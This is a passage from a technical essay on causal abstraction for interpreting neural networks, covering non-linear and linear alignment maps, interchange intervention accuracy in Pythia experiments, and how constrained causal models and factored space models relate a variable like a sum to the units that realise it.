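None of these assumptions is far-fetched. The paper proves that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models, because the last layer may be too narrow for every word to be a possible top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

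### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but finding it from data could still be infeasible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest used whole units, the next used rotations as in DAS, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks.

One set of experiments used the task with two pairs of objects, where each object is a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was over 99 per cent accurate. The apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the earlier layers well and the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the two comparisons are available early and have been combined by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm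 fitted every layer almost perfectly. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in a single final step. It stayed at around 50 per cent under every map. The network hadn't lost the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs had identical activations. When the map was trained on only 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99 per cent of them. The map was probably too small to hold the lookup table for the full training set.

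The other experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, on the task with Mary and John. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. A non-linear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. It also fitted the algorithm, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every step, including step zero.

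The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the score counts only answers after a swap, and the map can influence those answers. A network that cannot solve the task still makes its usual mistakes when the base and source are the same input, but a random sample contains very few such pairs. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to the score would reveal the worst cases.

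These experiments also test the score. An untrained network has no algorithm for the task, so a score of 100 per cent there means the method can't distinguish a real algorithm from none. We can run the opposite check on networks whose algorithm we know. In the rotated network, for example, S lies along the diagonal, so a good method should find it there and reject unit p. Until a score has passed both kinds of check, it is weak evidence about a language model whose algorithm nobody knows.

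The maps scored well on unseen test examples, so they had not just memorised individual sentences. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This means the maps depended on particular names, whereas an algorithm about which name comes first should work whatever the names are.

### Two inputs that always agree

Two algorithms may fit the data equally well, even with a very simple map. Suppose x and y are always equal in the data, and a variant of the small network computes o = 2h1 + h3. It still gives x + y + z on all four possible inputs, but it ignores y.

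The algorithm "compute V = 2y, then add z" is a perfect abstraction of the network when h1 stands for V. The labels never conflict, because h1 = x = y on every input, and swapping h1 gives the predicted output on all 16 pairs. Yet the algorithm computes V from y, the input that has no effect in the network.

Swapping h2, the unit that actually copies y, would match on only half of the pairs. So we can tell from interventions on the units that h1 affects the output and h2 does not, but not whether h1 gets its value from x or y. To find that out, we need inputs where x and y differ, such as (1, 0, 0), where the network outputs 2 but the algorithm predicts 0.

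The network's response to (1, 0, 0), which never occurs, matters if the claim is about what the network reads. It can reasonably be ignored if the claim is only about predicting the output on this data, where "2x + z" and "2y + z" are equally good. A researcher can usually feed a neural network an unusual input, although a very unusual one may trigger behaviour unrelated to the original question.

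The same problem can easily occur with language models. Suppose every prompt in the task with Mary and John repeated the second name. "The name that occurs twice" and "the second name" would then always be the same name, and a variable for one would pass every test for the other. Telling the two variables apart would require different prompts, such as ones that repeat the first name.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

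The usual way to rule out the lookup table is to allow only linear maps. This excludes W in the small network, because under a linear swap the source input can affect o only through a weighted sum of its values x and y, plus a constant. No such sum equals 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1 and equals 0 otherwise.

The restriction is justified only if networks represent variables linearly. A fair amount of evidence suggests that they often do. Geiger and colleagues list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks. A plausible reason is that later parts of a network can easily read information that is available as a weighted sum. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own ability, while the flexible map was near-perfect throughout. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*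 concedes that this makes the linear hypothesis attractive, but fails to turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues found the clearest counterexample when they trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol and whose size encodes its position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lie along one line, so no rotation can separate them. In another case, Kenneth Li and colleagues found a non-linear representation of the board in a model that plays Othello, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later reported a linear one.

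Some of the other evidence depends on what "linear" means. For example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* counts the circle of weekdays in language models as evidence against linearity, while Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but with more than one dimension. The second description seems better to me for choosing a map, because a flat circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that it can be swapped.

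Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but the studies they list all looked for linear representations. A variable with some other form would usually get a low score in such a study, and the researcher would conclude that the network doesn't compute it.

Linearity also doesn't exclude every bad explanation. Consider a network with two hidden units, u = x + y and v = x + y + z, and the output o = v. The linear coordinates u and v − u for this layer equal S = x + y and z. If we raise S by 2 and keep v − u fixed, both units rise by 2 and so does o. "Compute S, then add z" therefore fits perfectly, even though v gets the full sum directly from the inputs and u, the unit that holds S, has no connection to the output.

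We can detect the problem with an ordinary intervention, because x still affects o when we hold u fixed. Allowing only rotations also rules out this alignment. With a rotation, we must read and write a variable along the same direction, but here we read S from u alone and write it by changing both units. A paper that reports a linear alignment should therefore specify whether "linear" means any reversible linear map or only a rotation.

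### Fitting a network and explaining it

Philosophers had a similar debate long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a program is trivial if it only requires some mapping between physical states and program states. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it holds even with this causal requirement, as long as the map is unrestricted.

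*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the conclusion about implementation but denies that much follows from it about explanation. Anyone who has the lookup table for W can use it to set W in the small network, leave the other variables alone, and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation, and they take the same view of a logic circuit that works like the network with the idle unit. But in their view, many true claims of implementation explain very little.

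On their view, a good explanation should also predict what happens outside the cases used to find it, including on new inputs, after further training, and in tasks that nobody has defined precisely. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging whether the two items are the same, the child should also be able to compare arrows, as long as they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. In the small network, the input (2, 0, 0) gives h1 = 2, so S = 2 and o = S + z still holds. The lookup table for W assigns this state an arbitrary code, so it predicts nothing.

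There is some evidence that this works for real models. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then better predict how the models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might see the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The same kind of test gave the opposite result in the Pythia experiments, where accuracy on new names was low.

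Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the theorem's maps are hard to find in practice, and that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn them. Those networks did fail on the algorithm that stores the first object, but they fitted the others almost perfectly. The difficulty of learning the maps therefore rules out fewer algorithms than Geiger and colleagues imply.

The choice of map also affects claims about representation. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents a property when the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong about the property. If any map is allowed, the first two conditions become much too easy to meet, and a network would count as representing any variables we write into an algorithm.

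The third condition creates a different difficulty. A network might judge sameness correctly except for one pair of different shapes, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and the network makes no mistake under that algorithm. We can say that the network misrepresents those shapes only if we prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, which fits slightly worse. So the best explanation need not be the one with the highest interchange intervention accuracy.

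Researchers therefore have no general rule for which maps are legitimate. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Testing an alignment on new kinds of input seems more informative than arguing about the map in advance, because a lookup table will tend to do poorly on such inputs whatever its mathematical form.

More than one algorithm may still fit. In the small network, S and T both extend correctly to any numbers, and both use whole units with no transformation. The solution in this case is to claim less. Recorded activations are enough to show that h1 and h2 carry x + y. Interventions show that x and y affect o only through that sum, and the corresponding claim about y and z is also true. These two claims conflict only if we add that the network computes one of the sums first. No experiment on this network could support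 that, because the network adds all three units at once.

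## Causal models with constraints

Causal abstraction keeps S and the units in separate models, so we can't use either model to answer a question about both. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) puts the two levels in one model and links them with a constraint instead of an arrow. The paper is about causal models in general, and its examples come from medicine, geometry and units of measurement. No published work appears to apply its approach to a neural network.

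### Equations and permitted states

An ordinary structural causal model has a signature, which lists the variables and their possible values, and an equation for every endogenous variable. Beckers and colleagues add a set C of permitted states, where a state assigns a value to every variable, and let some endogenous variables have no equation. After an intervention, the solutions of the model are the states in C that satisfy all the remaining equations.

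Their main example is again cholesterol, which they take from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* by Spirtes and Scheines. Their total includes LDL, which builds up plaque in the arteries, HDL, which helps clear it, and also a third kind, VLDL, which raises the level of harmful triglycerides. Doctors have a practical reason to want all of these in one model, because LDL is very hard to measure directly and they estimate it from the total, the HDL level and the triglycerides.

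An ordinary causal model can't include LDL, HDL, VLDL and total cholesterol together, because it allows interventions on any combination of its variables. Leaving VLDL aside, someone could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though the first two add up to 190. The constrained model has equations that determine each of the three kinds from diet, and further equations for triglycerides and plaque, but none for the total. Instead, the set of allowed states, C, contains exactly those in which the total equals the sum of the three kinds. An intervention that raises LDL therefore also raises the total, and an intervention that sets all four to values that don't add up has no solution.

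The same device works for a weight in pounds and in kilograms, or for the temperature of a gas and the velocities of its molecules.

### Disconnecting a variable from its equation

Suppose a patient has an HDL level of 50, LDL of 120 and VLDL of 30, for a total of 200. Setting the total to 220 has no solution either, because the patient's diet still fixes the three kinds at values that add up to 200. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation, disc(X), which removes the equation for X so that only the constraints limit its value. The result of setting the total to 220 now depends on what else the researcher does:

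- With disc(LDL), LDL rises to 140 and plaque increases.
- With disc(HDL), HDL rises to 70 and plaque decreases.
- With disc(VLDL), VLDL rises to 50, which raises the triglycerides and, through them, plaque.
- If the researcher disconnects all three, any amounts that add up to 220 are a solution. This is an ambiguous intervention, a term that also comes from Spirtes and Scheines.

The old diet trials with contradictory results were, in these terms, different interventions under one name.

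Forgetting to disconnect a variable can give misleading results. Beckers and colleagues count a claim about an intervention as true if it holds in every solution, so if there are no solutions, every claim is true. In one of their examples, a model records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a vulnerable patient gets heatstroke at 40 °C or above. The actual temperature is 35 °C. If someone sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104 without disconnecting the Celsius one, there is no solution, so "the patient gets heatstroke" and "the patient doesn't get heatstroke" are both true. After disc(Celsius), the constraint gives 40 °C and only the first claim is true. Anyone who uses these models therefore has to check that a solution exists before drawing conclusions from them.

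If the variables have finitely many values, disconnecting X has the same effect as setting X to each of its possible values in turn and keeping the solutions. Beckers and colleagues add this rule to an existing list of axioms for causal models, adjust another axiom, and prove that every statement that holds in all finite constrained models follows from the revised list.

### The small network with S = h1 + h2

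In the small network, the units and outputs keep their equations, S has no equation, and C contains the states in which S = h1 + h2. On the input (1, 1, 0), S is 2. The table shows what happens when a researcher sets S to 1.

| Disconnected | (h1, h2) | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no solution | – | – |
| h1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| h2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | −1 or 1 |

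In the last row, the claim "o = 1" is true because it holds in both solutions. The claims "d = 1" and "d = −1" are both false, but "d is 1 or −1" is true. The model thus includes d without giving it a wrong equation, which a high-level model whose only information about h1 and h2 is S could not do.

The model with constraints also gives the correct result for the intervention do(S = 2) on the input (0, 0, 0), where the Bayes nets failed. Disconnecting only h1 isn't enough, because h2 stays at 0 and h1 can't be 2. Disconnecting both units leaves (1, 1) as the only solution, with o = 2 and d = 0, as in the network. The earlier question of whether o depends on S or on the units no longer matters. The equation o = aS + (1 − a)(h1 + h2) + z gives the same answer for every value of a, because S equals h1 + h2 in every permitted state.

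This is close to Woodward's reply to the exclusion argument, which is that an experimenter who changes S should let its realisers change to fit. Beckers and colleagues say their framework can be seen as formalising his informal suggestions. Changing S while holding the units fixed has no solution, and disconnecting the units provides the exemption Woodward asked for, since they no longer have to be held fixed.

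In practice, a researcher can't set S directly and has to translate the operation into one on activations. Setting S to 1 with h1 disconnected means replacing the equation for h1 with h1 = 1 − h2. This is a soft intervention, since the new value of h1 depends on the input.

Real activations aren't limited to 0 and 1, which makes the last row of the table much more ambiguous. The pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) also add up to 1. The output o is still 1 for all such pairs, but d can be any number.

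### Which variable stays put

Beckers and colleagues use a point on a plane to show that the choice of what to disconnect can matter even when each choice has a single solution. Their model describes the point by its horizontal position and height, and also by its distance and direction from the origin, with an equation for each of the four. Someone who changes the horizontal position can hold the height fixed, which slides the point sideways. They can instead hold the direction fixed, which slides it along the line through the origin, or the distance, which rotates it around the origin.

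The rotated network, whose units are p = S + z and q = S − z, works in the same way. Let r = (p − q)/2 be its internal copy of z, and give p, q, r and S each an equation in terms of the inputs. On the input (0, 0, 1), p = 1, q = −1, r = 1 and S = 0. If a researcher sets S to 2 and leaves only one of the other three connected, the results are:

| Stays connected | p | q | r | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
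| r | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| q | 5 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| p | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The algorithm "compute S, then add z" predicts 3, so only the first row agrees with it. The choice of realiser changes both d and o here, whereas in the original network it never affected o. Distributed alignment search makes the first choice implicitly, because it leaves the perpendicular part of the activations unchanged. With a constraint, the researcher has to state that choice explicitly.

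### From an abstraction to a constraint

Beckers and colleagues also show how to turn a causal abstraction into a single constrained model. The new model combines the variables and equations of both models, and C contains the states in which the alignment map takes the low-level half to the high-level half. For the small network, the algorithm gets its own copies of the inputs and output, x′, y′, z′ and o′, with the equations S = x′ + y′ and o′ = S + z′. In C, each copy equals its original and S equals h1 + h2.

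S now has its own equation, so interventions on the units need disconnection too. On the input (1, 1, 0), do(h1 = 0) has no solution, because the algorithm still computes S = 2 while the units add up to 1. With disc(S), the solution is S = 1 and o = o′ = 1. In the simpler model, S has no equation, so do(h1 = 0) has a solution without disconnection.

The combined model can handle interventions that causal abstraction leaves out. For example, do(h1 = 1) has no counterpart in the algorithm, but once S is disconnected, the combined model has a solution under this intervention on every input.

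The recipe doesn't check whether the abstraction is correct. Suppose the algorithm also contains the earlier mistaken equation, "d′ = x′ − y′ if S = 1, and 0 otherwise", and C requires d′ = d. On the input (1, 1, 0), do(h1 = 0, h2 = 1) with S disconnected gives d = −1 and d′ = 0, so there is no solution. A missing solution can therefore mean that the intervention contradicts itself, that the researcher forgot to disconnect something, or that the algorithm is wrong. Distinguishing these cases would be useful, since only the last is a discovery about the network.

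Beckers and colleagues name two features of causal abstraction that the recipe doesn't directly capture. One is the set of allowed interventions. They suggest treating a disallowed intervention as one without a solution, but they want a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful. For example, if activations in the small network can be any real number, do(S = 3) has solutions once both units are disconnected, even though no input ever produces S = 3. Nothing in the model marks this intervention as more doubtful than do(S = 1).

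Exact constraints also don't allow for networks that only approximate the algorithm. If h1 were 0.9x instead of x, the units would add up to 1.9 on the input (1, 1, 0) while the algorithm computed S = 2, and the constraint would rule out even a normal run. Beckers and colleagues propose measuring the distance between states and accepting any state within some tolerance α of a permitted one. A tolerance of 0.1 would be enough here if the distance is the largest difference in any one variable.

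A tolerance would suit small errors that occur everywhere, but errors in language models are often of another kind. For example, patches between Llama's arithmetic tasks often produced a completely different answer, and a tolerance wide enough to accept these failures would accept nearly anything.

### Constraints that switch off

In *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2019), Blom, Bongers and Mooij had already proposed causal constraints models, a related class for systems that settle into an equilibrium. They study a chemical reaction in which an enzyme binds a substrate to form a complex, which then releases a product and the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The final concentrations depend on the initial amounts of enzyme and complex.

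They prove that no structural causal model of the four final concentrations can represent this. If an experimenter fixes three of them, the fourth settles at a value that depends only on those three and the reaction rates. This determines all four structural equations, and none of them contains the starting amounts. But when nobody intervenes, the equilibrium does depend on the starting amounts, so the equations have several solutions and don't determine which one is correct.

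The missing information is the conservation law that the amount of free enzyme plus the amount of complex stays constant unless someone intervenes on either of them. A causal constraints model therefore lists, for each relation, the interventions under which it holds. An ordinary structural equation is the special case of a relation that holds unless someone intervenes on the variable it determines. If an experimenter fixes the complex at the wrong level, the difference between the substrate and enzyme concentrations never settles, so the system has no equilibrium, which the model correctly represents by having no solution.

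Functional laws, as Blom and colleagues call them, are relations that hold under every intervention. The ideal gas law for a gas in a fixed volume is an example. An ordinary model would need the law twice, as an equation for pressure and as one for temperature, and would still let someone set both to values that violate it. In a causal constraints model of the small network, S = h1 + h2 would be a functional law.

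This approach differs from disconnection when someone sets S. The modeller could specify that h1 = x holds unless someone intervenes on h1 or S. On the input (1, 1, 0), do(S = 1) then gives (0, 1), and a researcher who wants (1, 0) needs a different model. Beckers and colleagues point out that Blom and colleagues have no counterpart to disconnection, although their constraints are more general in other ways. Disconnection seems to suit neural networks better, because researchers try many ways of changing the same variable in the same network.

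### Models without equations

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, drop equations. Their model is a function that takes the values of the exogenous variables and an allowed intervention, and returns a set of outcomes. The only condition is that the outcomes obey the intervention. They designed it for systems that change continuously over time. Such a system has infinitely many variables, one for every instant, and its equations can't be solved in order because there is no first one to solve. They also prove that these models can represent exactly the same systems as causal constraints models.

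One of their examples has only three variables. Suzy plays a game with two shells, one of which hides a dollar. When she turns over one shell, the house turns over the other, and she wins the dollar if it was under the shell she picked. Both shells end up turned over whichever one she picks, so no equation can calculate her winnings from the state of the shells. Her winnings depend on the intervention itself, which is her turning over a particular shell. An ordinary model would need an extra variable for her choice.

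A feedforward network doesn't need this freedom, because any two interventions that leave a whole layer with the same activations lead to the same output. The freedom also requires a much longer description. With interventions on any combination of the units, S and the two outputs, a plain list of outcomes for the small network has 17,280 entries (2,160 interventions on each of eight inputs), while the constrained model has five equations and one constraint. Beckers and colleagues also consider constraints more practical for many applications, though they accept that Peters and Halpern's models are more expressive.

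A milder generalisation keeps the equations but lets them return several values. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) gives the example of a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. An ordinary model's equations determine whether she would have recovered with treatment, whereas his can leave both outcomes possible. In the small network, such an equation could allow the units to be (0, 1) or (1, 0) when S = 1. But it could not replace a constraint, because it makes S a cause of the units, so do(h1 = 1, h2 = 1) on the input (0, 0, 0) would leave S at 0.

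### Independence and the direction of realisation

None of these models has an independence test comparable to d-separation. Blom and colleagues list the lack of a graphical representation as a disadvantage of their models, and Peters and Halpern concede that directed acyclic graphs, and the rules Pearl built on them, do not apply to theirs. Beckers and colleagues offer axioms for reasoning about interventions, but no probabilities. One could put a distribution over the inputs, as in an ordinary model, but an ambiguous intervention would still return a set of realisers without their probabilities.

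Sets of equations that have a unique solution are a partial exception. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) derives a graph from the order in which the equations can be solved, and d-separation applies to this graph. In the paper's example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the graph shows that the settled water level is independent of the inflow given the outflow.

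This doesn't solve the problem for the small network. Writing the output as o = S + h3 gives a graph with an arrow from S to o, which doesn't show that S and o are independent given the units. Writing it as o = h1 + h2 + h3 gives a graph with arrows from the units to o, which doesn't show that the units and o are independent given S. The two versions have the same solutions in the constrained model but give different graphs, and no graph read by d-separation can show both independences. Both graphs also have arrows from the units to S, as if the units caused their own sum.

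The constraint itself has the opposite fault, since it has no direction. The states in which S = h1 + h2 are the same states in which h1 = S − h2, so C can't show that the units make up S rather than the other way round. It relates a sum to its parts in the same way it would relate a weight in pounds to that weight in kilograms. A modeller can hint at the difference by giving equations to the units and not to S, but the recipe for abstractions gives equations to both levels, which removes the hint.

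Choosing what to disconnect also becomes harder in a layer of realistic size. Suppose S is the sum of 1,000 units and a researcher wants to raise it by 10. If they disconnect one unit, that unit must supply the whole increase, which may push it far outside its normal range. If they disconnect all of them, there are infinitely many solutions, and most look nothing like the activations the network produces. A swap along the direction of the sum would raise every unit by 0.01, while an interchange intervention on all the units would copy their values from an input where S is 10 higher. The constraint doesn't determine which of these is most realistic, because that depends on the activations that occur in the network.

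## Factored space models

A constraint puts S and the units in one model, but it provides no test for independence and doesn't show that the units make up S rather than the other way round. Factored space models, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2024, provide both an independence test and an ordering of the variables. They replace the causal graph with a list of independent factors and treat every function of those factors as a variable, so S is a variable in the same sense as h1.

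The idea grew out of finite factored sets. Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that Pearl's methods for inferring causal order from statistics also need someone to choose the variables. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may be reasoning about the wrong variables. One way to avoid the choice is to include every variable definable on the set of possible states. But many of these variables are exact functions of others, as S is of the pair H = (h1, h2), and Pearl's methods handle such variables badly.

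### Histories

A factored space consists of every combination of values of its factors, and the theory covers only probability distributions in which the factors are independent. In the small network the factors are the inputs x, y and z, which give eight states. A variable is any way of dividing the states into groups. Eight states can be divided in 4,140 ways, and h1, S, H, o and d are five of these.

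The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. So h1 has the history {x}, S and H both have {x, y}, and o has {x, y, z}.

Histories can also depend on a condition, such as S = 1. Among the states that satisfy the condition, the history of a variable is then the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements:

- The factors in the set determine the variable.
- Every combination of their values that occurs also occurs with every combination of the other factors' values that occurs.

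The second requirement keeps h1 and h2 from being treated as unrelated when S = 1. They are related, because h1 = 1 − h2, even though x alone determines h1 and y alone determines h2. Since x = 1 now occurs only with y = 0, the set {x} fails the second requirement, and the history of h1 grows to {x, y}. The factor z still combines freely with x and y, and o = 1 + z, so the history of o shrinks to {z}.

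| Variable | No condition | Given S = 1 | Given S = 0 or S = 2 | Given any value of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | x, y | none | none |
| S | x, y | none | none | none |
| H | x, y | x, y | none | none |
| o | x, y, z | z | z | z |

A variable has an empty history when the condition leaves it only one possible value.

### Structural independence

Two variables A and B are structurally independent given C if, for every value of C, their conditional histories have no factor in common. The main theorem connects this with ordinary probability:

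hist(A | C = c) ∩ hist(B | C = c) = ∅ for every value c
if and only if
A is independent of B given C in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

The criterion is sound, because disjoint histories guarantee independence whatever the probabilities of the factors are. It is also complete, because if the histories overlap, some choice of those probabilities makes A and B dependent. D-separation is also sound and complete for the nodes of a graph, but this result covers every function of the factors.

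The factored space model correctly represents both independences that caused the Bayes net to fail. Given S, the history of o is always {z} and the history of H is {x, y} or empty, so o is independent of H. Given H, the history of S is empty, so o is independent of S. Without conditioning, the history of o shares x and y with the joint history of H and S, so the theory also correctly allows o to depend on them. These facts are consistent because structural independence doesn't obey the intersection axiom.

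It also detects that h2 and y are independent given S and h1, which D-separation missed. Given S and h1, h2 has only one possible value, so its history is empty. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, explains the difference between the two criteria. D-separation uses only the fact that some node is a function of others, whereas a factored space specifies the function. For example, in the earlier variant with a weight of 1.1 from h1 to o, the history of o given S = 1 is {x, y, z} instead of {z}.

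### Coincidences and the choice of factors

A particular distribution can also contain independences that are not structural. Let W be 1 if x and y differ and 0 otherwise. W has the history {x, y}, which overlaps with that of x. With fair inputs, x and W are still independent, but only because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If y were 1 in 90 per cent of runs, W would be 1 with probability 0.9 when x = 0 and 0.1 when x = 1.

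This is a weakness because fair inputs are common in experiments. In the small network, x is independent of y and of W separately, but not of the pair, since y and W together determine x. Structural independence can't produce this pattern, because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories. Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to treat a uniform distribution over four states, which is the joint distribution of x and y here.

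When probabilities are uneven, we can use independences to tell which variables are more basic. Garrabrant illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could instead call it "bleen" if it is blue and 0 or green and 1, and "grue" otherwise. Colour and number each have one factor in their history, while whether the symbol is bleen or grue has two. Garrabrant thinks this gives some formal content to the intuition that colour and number are the better concepts.

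When the inputs are fair, the data give no reason to prefer the natural factors. Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorisations of a set of eight states. Of these, 840 use three two-valued factors, and the factors in every one are independent under a uniform distribution. So x, W and z would serve as well as x, y and z, and y would then be a derived variable with the history {x, W}. A researcher who supplies the inputs knows how they were generated and needn't infer the factors. But this theory would not help someone discover a network's "natural" high-level variables from uniform data.

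### Structural time and realisation

The theory also defines an order on variables, called structural time. A comes before B if B's history contains all of A's, and strictly before B if B's history also contains something else. This order fits Bayes nets because, as Mayer explains, one can translate any directed acyclic graph into a factored space in which ancestors come before their descendants. D-separation alone often doesn't determine the direction of some arrows, but together with this order it determines the whole graph.

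Structural time isn't a good way to distinguish realisation from causation, as the following comparison shows. The comparison applies the definitions to the small network and isn't a result from the papers.

| Pair | Relation in the network | Histories | Structural time |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and o | cause and effect | {x} and {x, y, z} | h1 strictly before o |
| h1 and S | part and whole | {x} and {x, y} | h1 strictly before S |
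| x and h1 | cause and effect | {x} and {x} | neither strictly before the other |
| H and S | realiser and realised | {x, y} and {x, y} | neither strictly before the other |

The tie between H and S seems right, since the units and their sum exist at the same moment. But h1 comes strictly before both S and o, although it is part of S and a cause of o. And x ties with h1, although x causes h1. Ties and strict precedence therefore each occur both with and without causation.

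In the rotated network, the units are p = S + z and q = S − z. Each unit has the history {x, y, z}, while S has the history {x, y}, so S comes strictly before both of the units that realise it. Whether a part comes before or after the whole therefore depends on how the network encodes the sum.

Noise would help a little. If h1 sometimes miscopied x, and an independent factor determined when, the history of h1 would include that factor, so x would come strictly before h1. But h1 would still come strictly before S, and H and S would still tie because computing a sum from its parts adds no randomness. A trained network also normally has no noise between its layers.

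In realistic networks the ordering mostly disappears, because a typical unit in the first hidden layer already depends on every input factor. If every hidden unit depends on all of them, the units all have the same history, and structural time doesn't distinguish early layers from late ones.

For whole layers, structural time can even run backwards. In a plain feedforward network, each layer is a function of the one before it, so its history can lose factors but never gain any. If we added an output equal to S to the small network, the output's history would be {x, y} and the hidden layer's would be {x, y, z}, so the effect would come strictly before its cause. I think it is better to use structural time here to compare which inputs matter to which variables, and to take the order of computation from the network's architecture.

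### Something like an intervention

Garrabrant and colleagues do not define interventions in the main text of their paper. The closest idea is the "chimera function" in Garrabrant's 2021 work on finite factored sets. This function combines two states by taking some factors from one and the rest from the other. For example, taking x and y from (1, 1, 0) and z from (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 1, 1), for which o = 3. The algorithm "compute S, then add z" gave the same answer for the corresponding interchange intervention.

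The chimera function changes factors, so it can change a variable in a definite way only if the variable's new value determines all the factors in its history. Garrabrant calls such variables counterfactable. In the small network, h1 is counterfactable because h1 = 1 means x = 1, and H is counterfactable too. S isn't, because S = 1 doesn't determine which of x and y is 1.

S is counterfactable only in a weaker sense, relative to some variables. A variable A is counterfactable relative to a variable B if, given A, the factors in A's history are independent of B. Given S = 1, x and y have the joint history {x, y} and o has the history {z}, so S is counterfactable relative to o. The output d also has the history {x, y} given S = 1, so S is not counterfactable relative to d. This matches the effect of do(S = 1), which is definite on o and ambiguous on d. The theory therefore identifies which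 outputs the ambiguity affects without the need to try each realiser. Garrabrant presents the idea in a section he describes as speculative.

However, these changes act on the factors, not the activations. To make h1 equal 1, the chimera function also sets x to 1. The intervention do(h1 = 1) on the input (0, 0, 0) leaves x at 0, and no state of the factored space has x = 0 and h1 = 1. The theory therefore can't distinguish the small network from one in which o depends directly on x and h1 has no effect, because both have the same factors and every variable is the same function of them.

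A researcher could fix this by adding the experiment to the model. A new factor i would have the values "leave h1 alone", "set h1 to 0" and "set h1 to 1", and the researcher would choose its value independently of the input. The history of h1 becomes {x, i}, so x now comes strictly before h1. The history of o gains i in the ordinary network but not in the one where h1 is idle. But the researcher has to run the network or use its structural equations to fill in the new states, so the factored space organises the results of interventions that another model has defined.

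### Real inputs and activations

The 2024 theory covers only discrete variables, and extending it to infinitely many factors is difficult. Garrabrant gives an example equivalent to an infinite series of independent coin flips. One variable records whether every flip is heads, and another whether every flip is tails. Both seem to depend on every coin. But in any distribution with independent flips, at least one of these outcomes has probability zero, which makes the two variables independent. Overlapping histories would then no longer guarantee that two variables are dependent in some such distribution.

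Mayer proves a general version of the theorem that covers continuous variables and infinitely many factors. This version starts from a reference distribution and ignores differences that have probability zero under it. A history given a variable is a set of factors that may change with the outcome. In the table above, for example, the history of H is {x, y} when S = 1 and empty otherwise. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories are disjoint with probability one.

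For neural networks, finding independent factors is probably a bigger obstacle than continuity, because digital inputs and activations take finitely many values. Neighbouring pixels and the words of a sentence depend on each other, so they can't be the factors. If we treat the whole input as one factor, every variable that isn't constant has the same history. In the small network, o and H would then no longer be independent given S. This is correct, because with a single factor the theory allows any distribution over the eight inputs. If z tended to equal x, for example, learning which unit is on would give information about o.

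Prompts built from a template are more promising. In the arithmetic prompts given to Llama, the starting month and the number to add could be independent factors. Even then, structural independence is all or nothing. A weight of 1.0001 from h1 to o destroys the independence of o and H given S, just as a weight of 2 does. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, which can be close to perfect when an algorithm nearly fits a network, a history has no intermediate value for a near fit.

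Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an interest but don't develop the idea. Mayer applies the extended theory to structural causal models and recovers a causal direction in a toy setting. No one seems to have applied factored space models to a trained network yet.

### Causal spaces

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a product of sets but makes interventions part of the definition. It defines a causal space as a probability space with several components, together with a causal kernel for each set of components. The causal kernel K_U(u, A) gives the probability of event A after someone sets the components in U to the values u.

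The only two axioms are that setting nothing leaves the original probabilities unchanged and that components have the values they are set to. If the components in U are set at random according to a distribution Q, the probability of the event A is the average of K_U(u, A) over values u drawn from Q.

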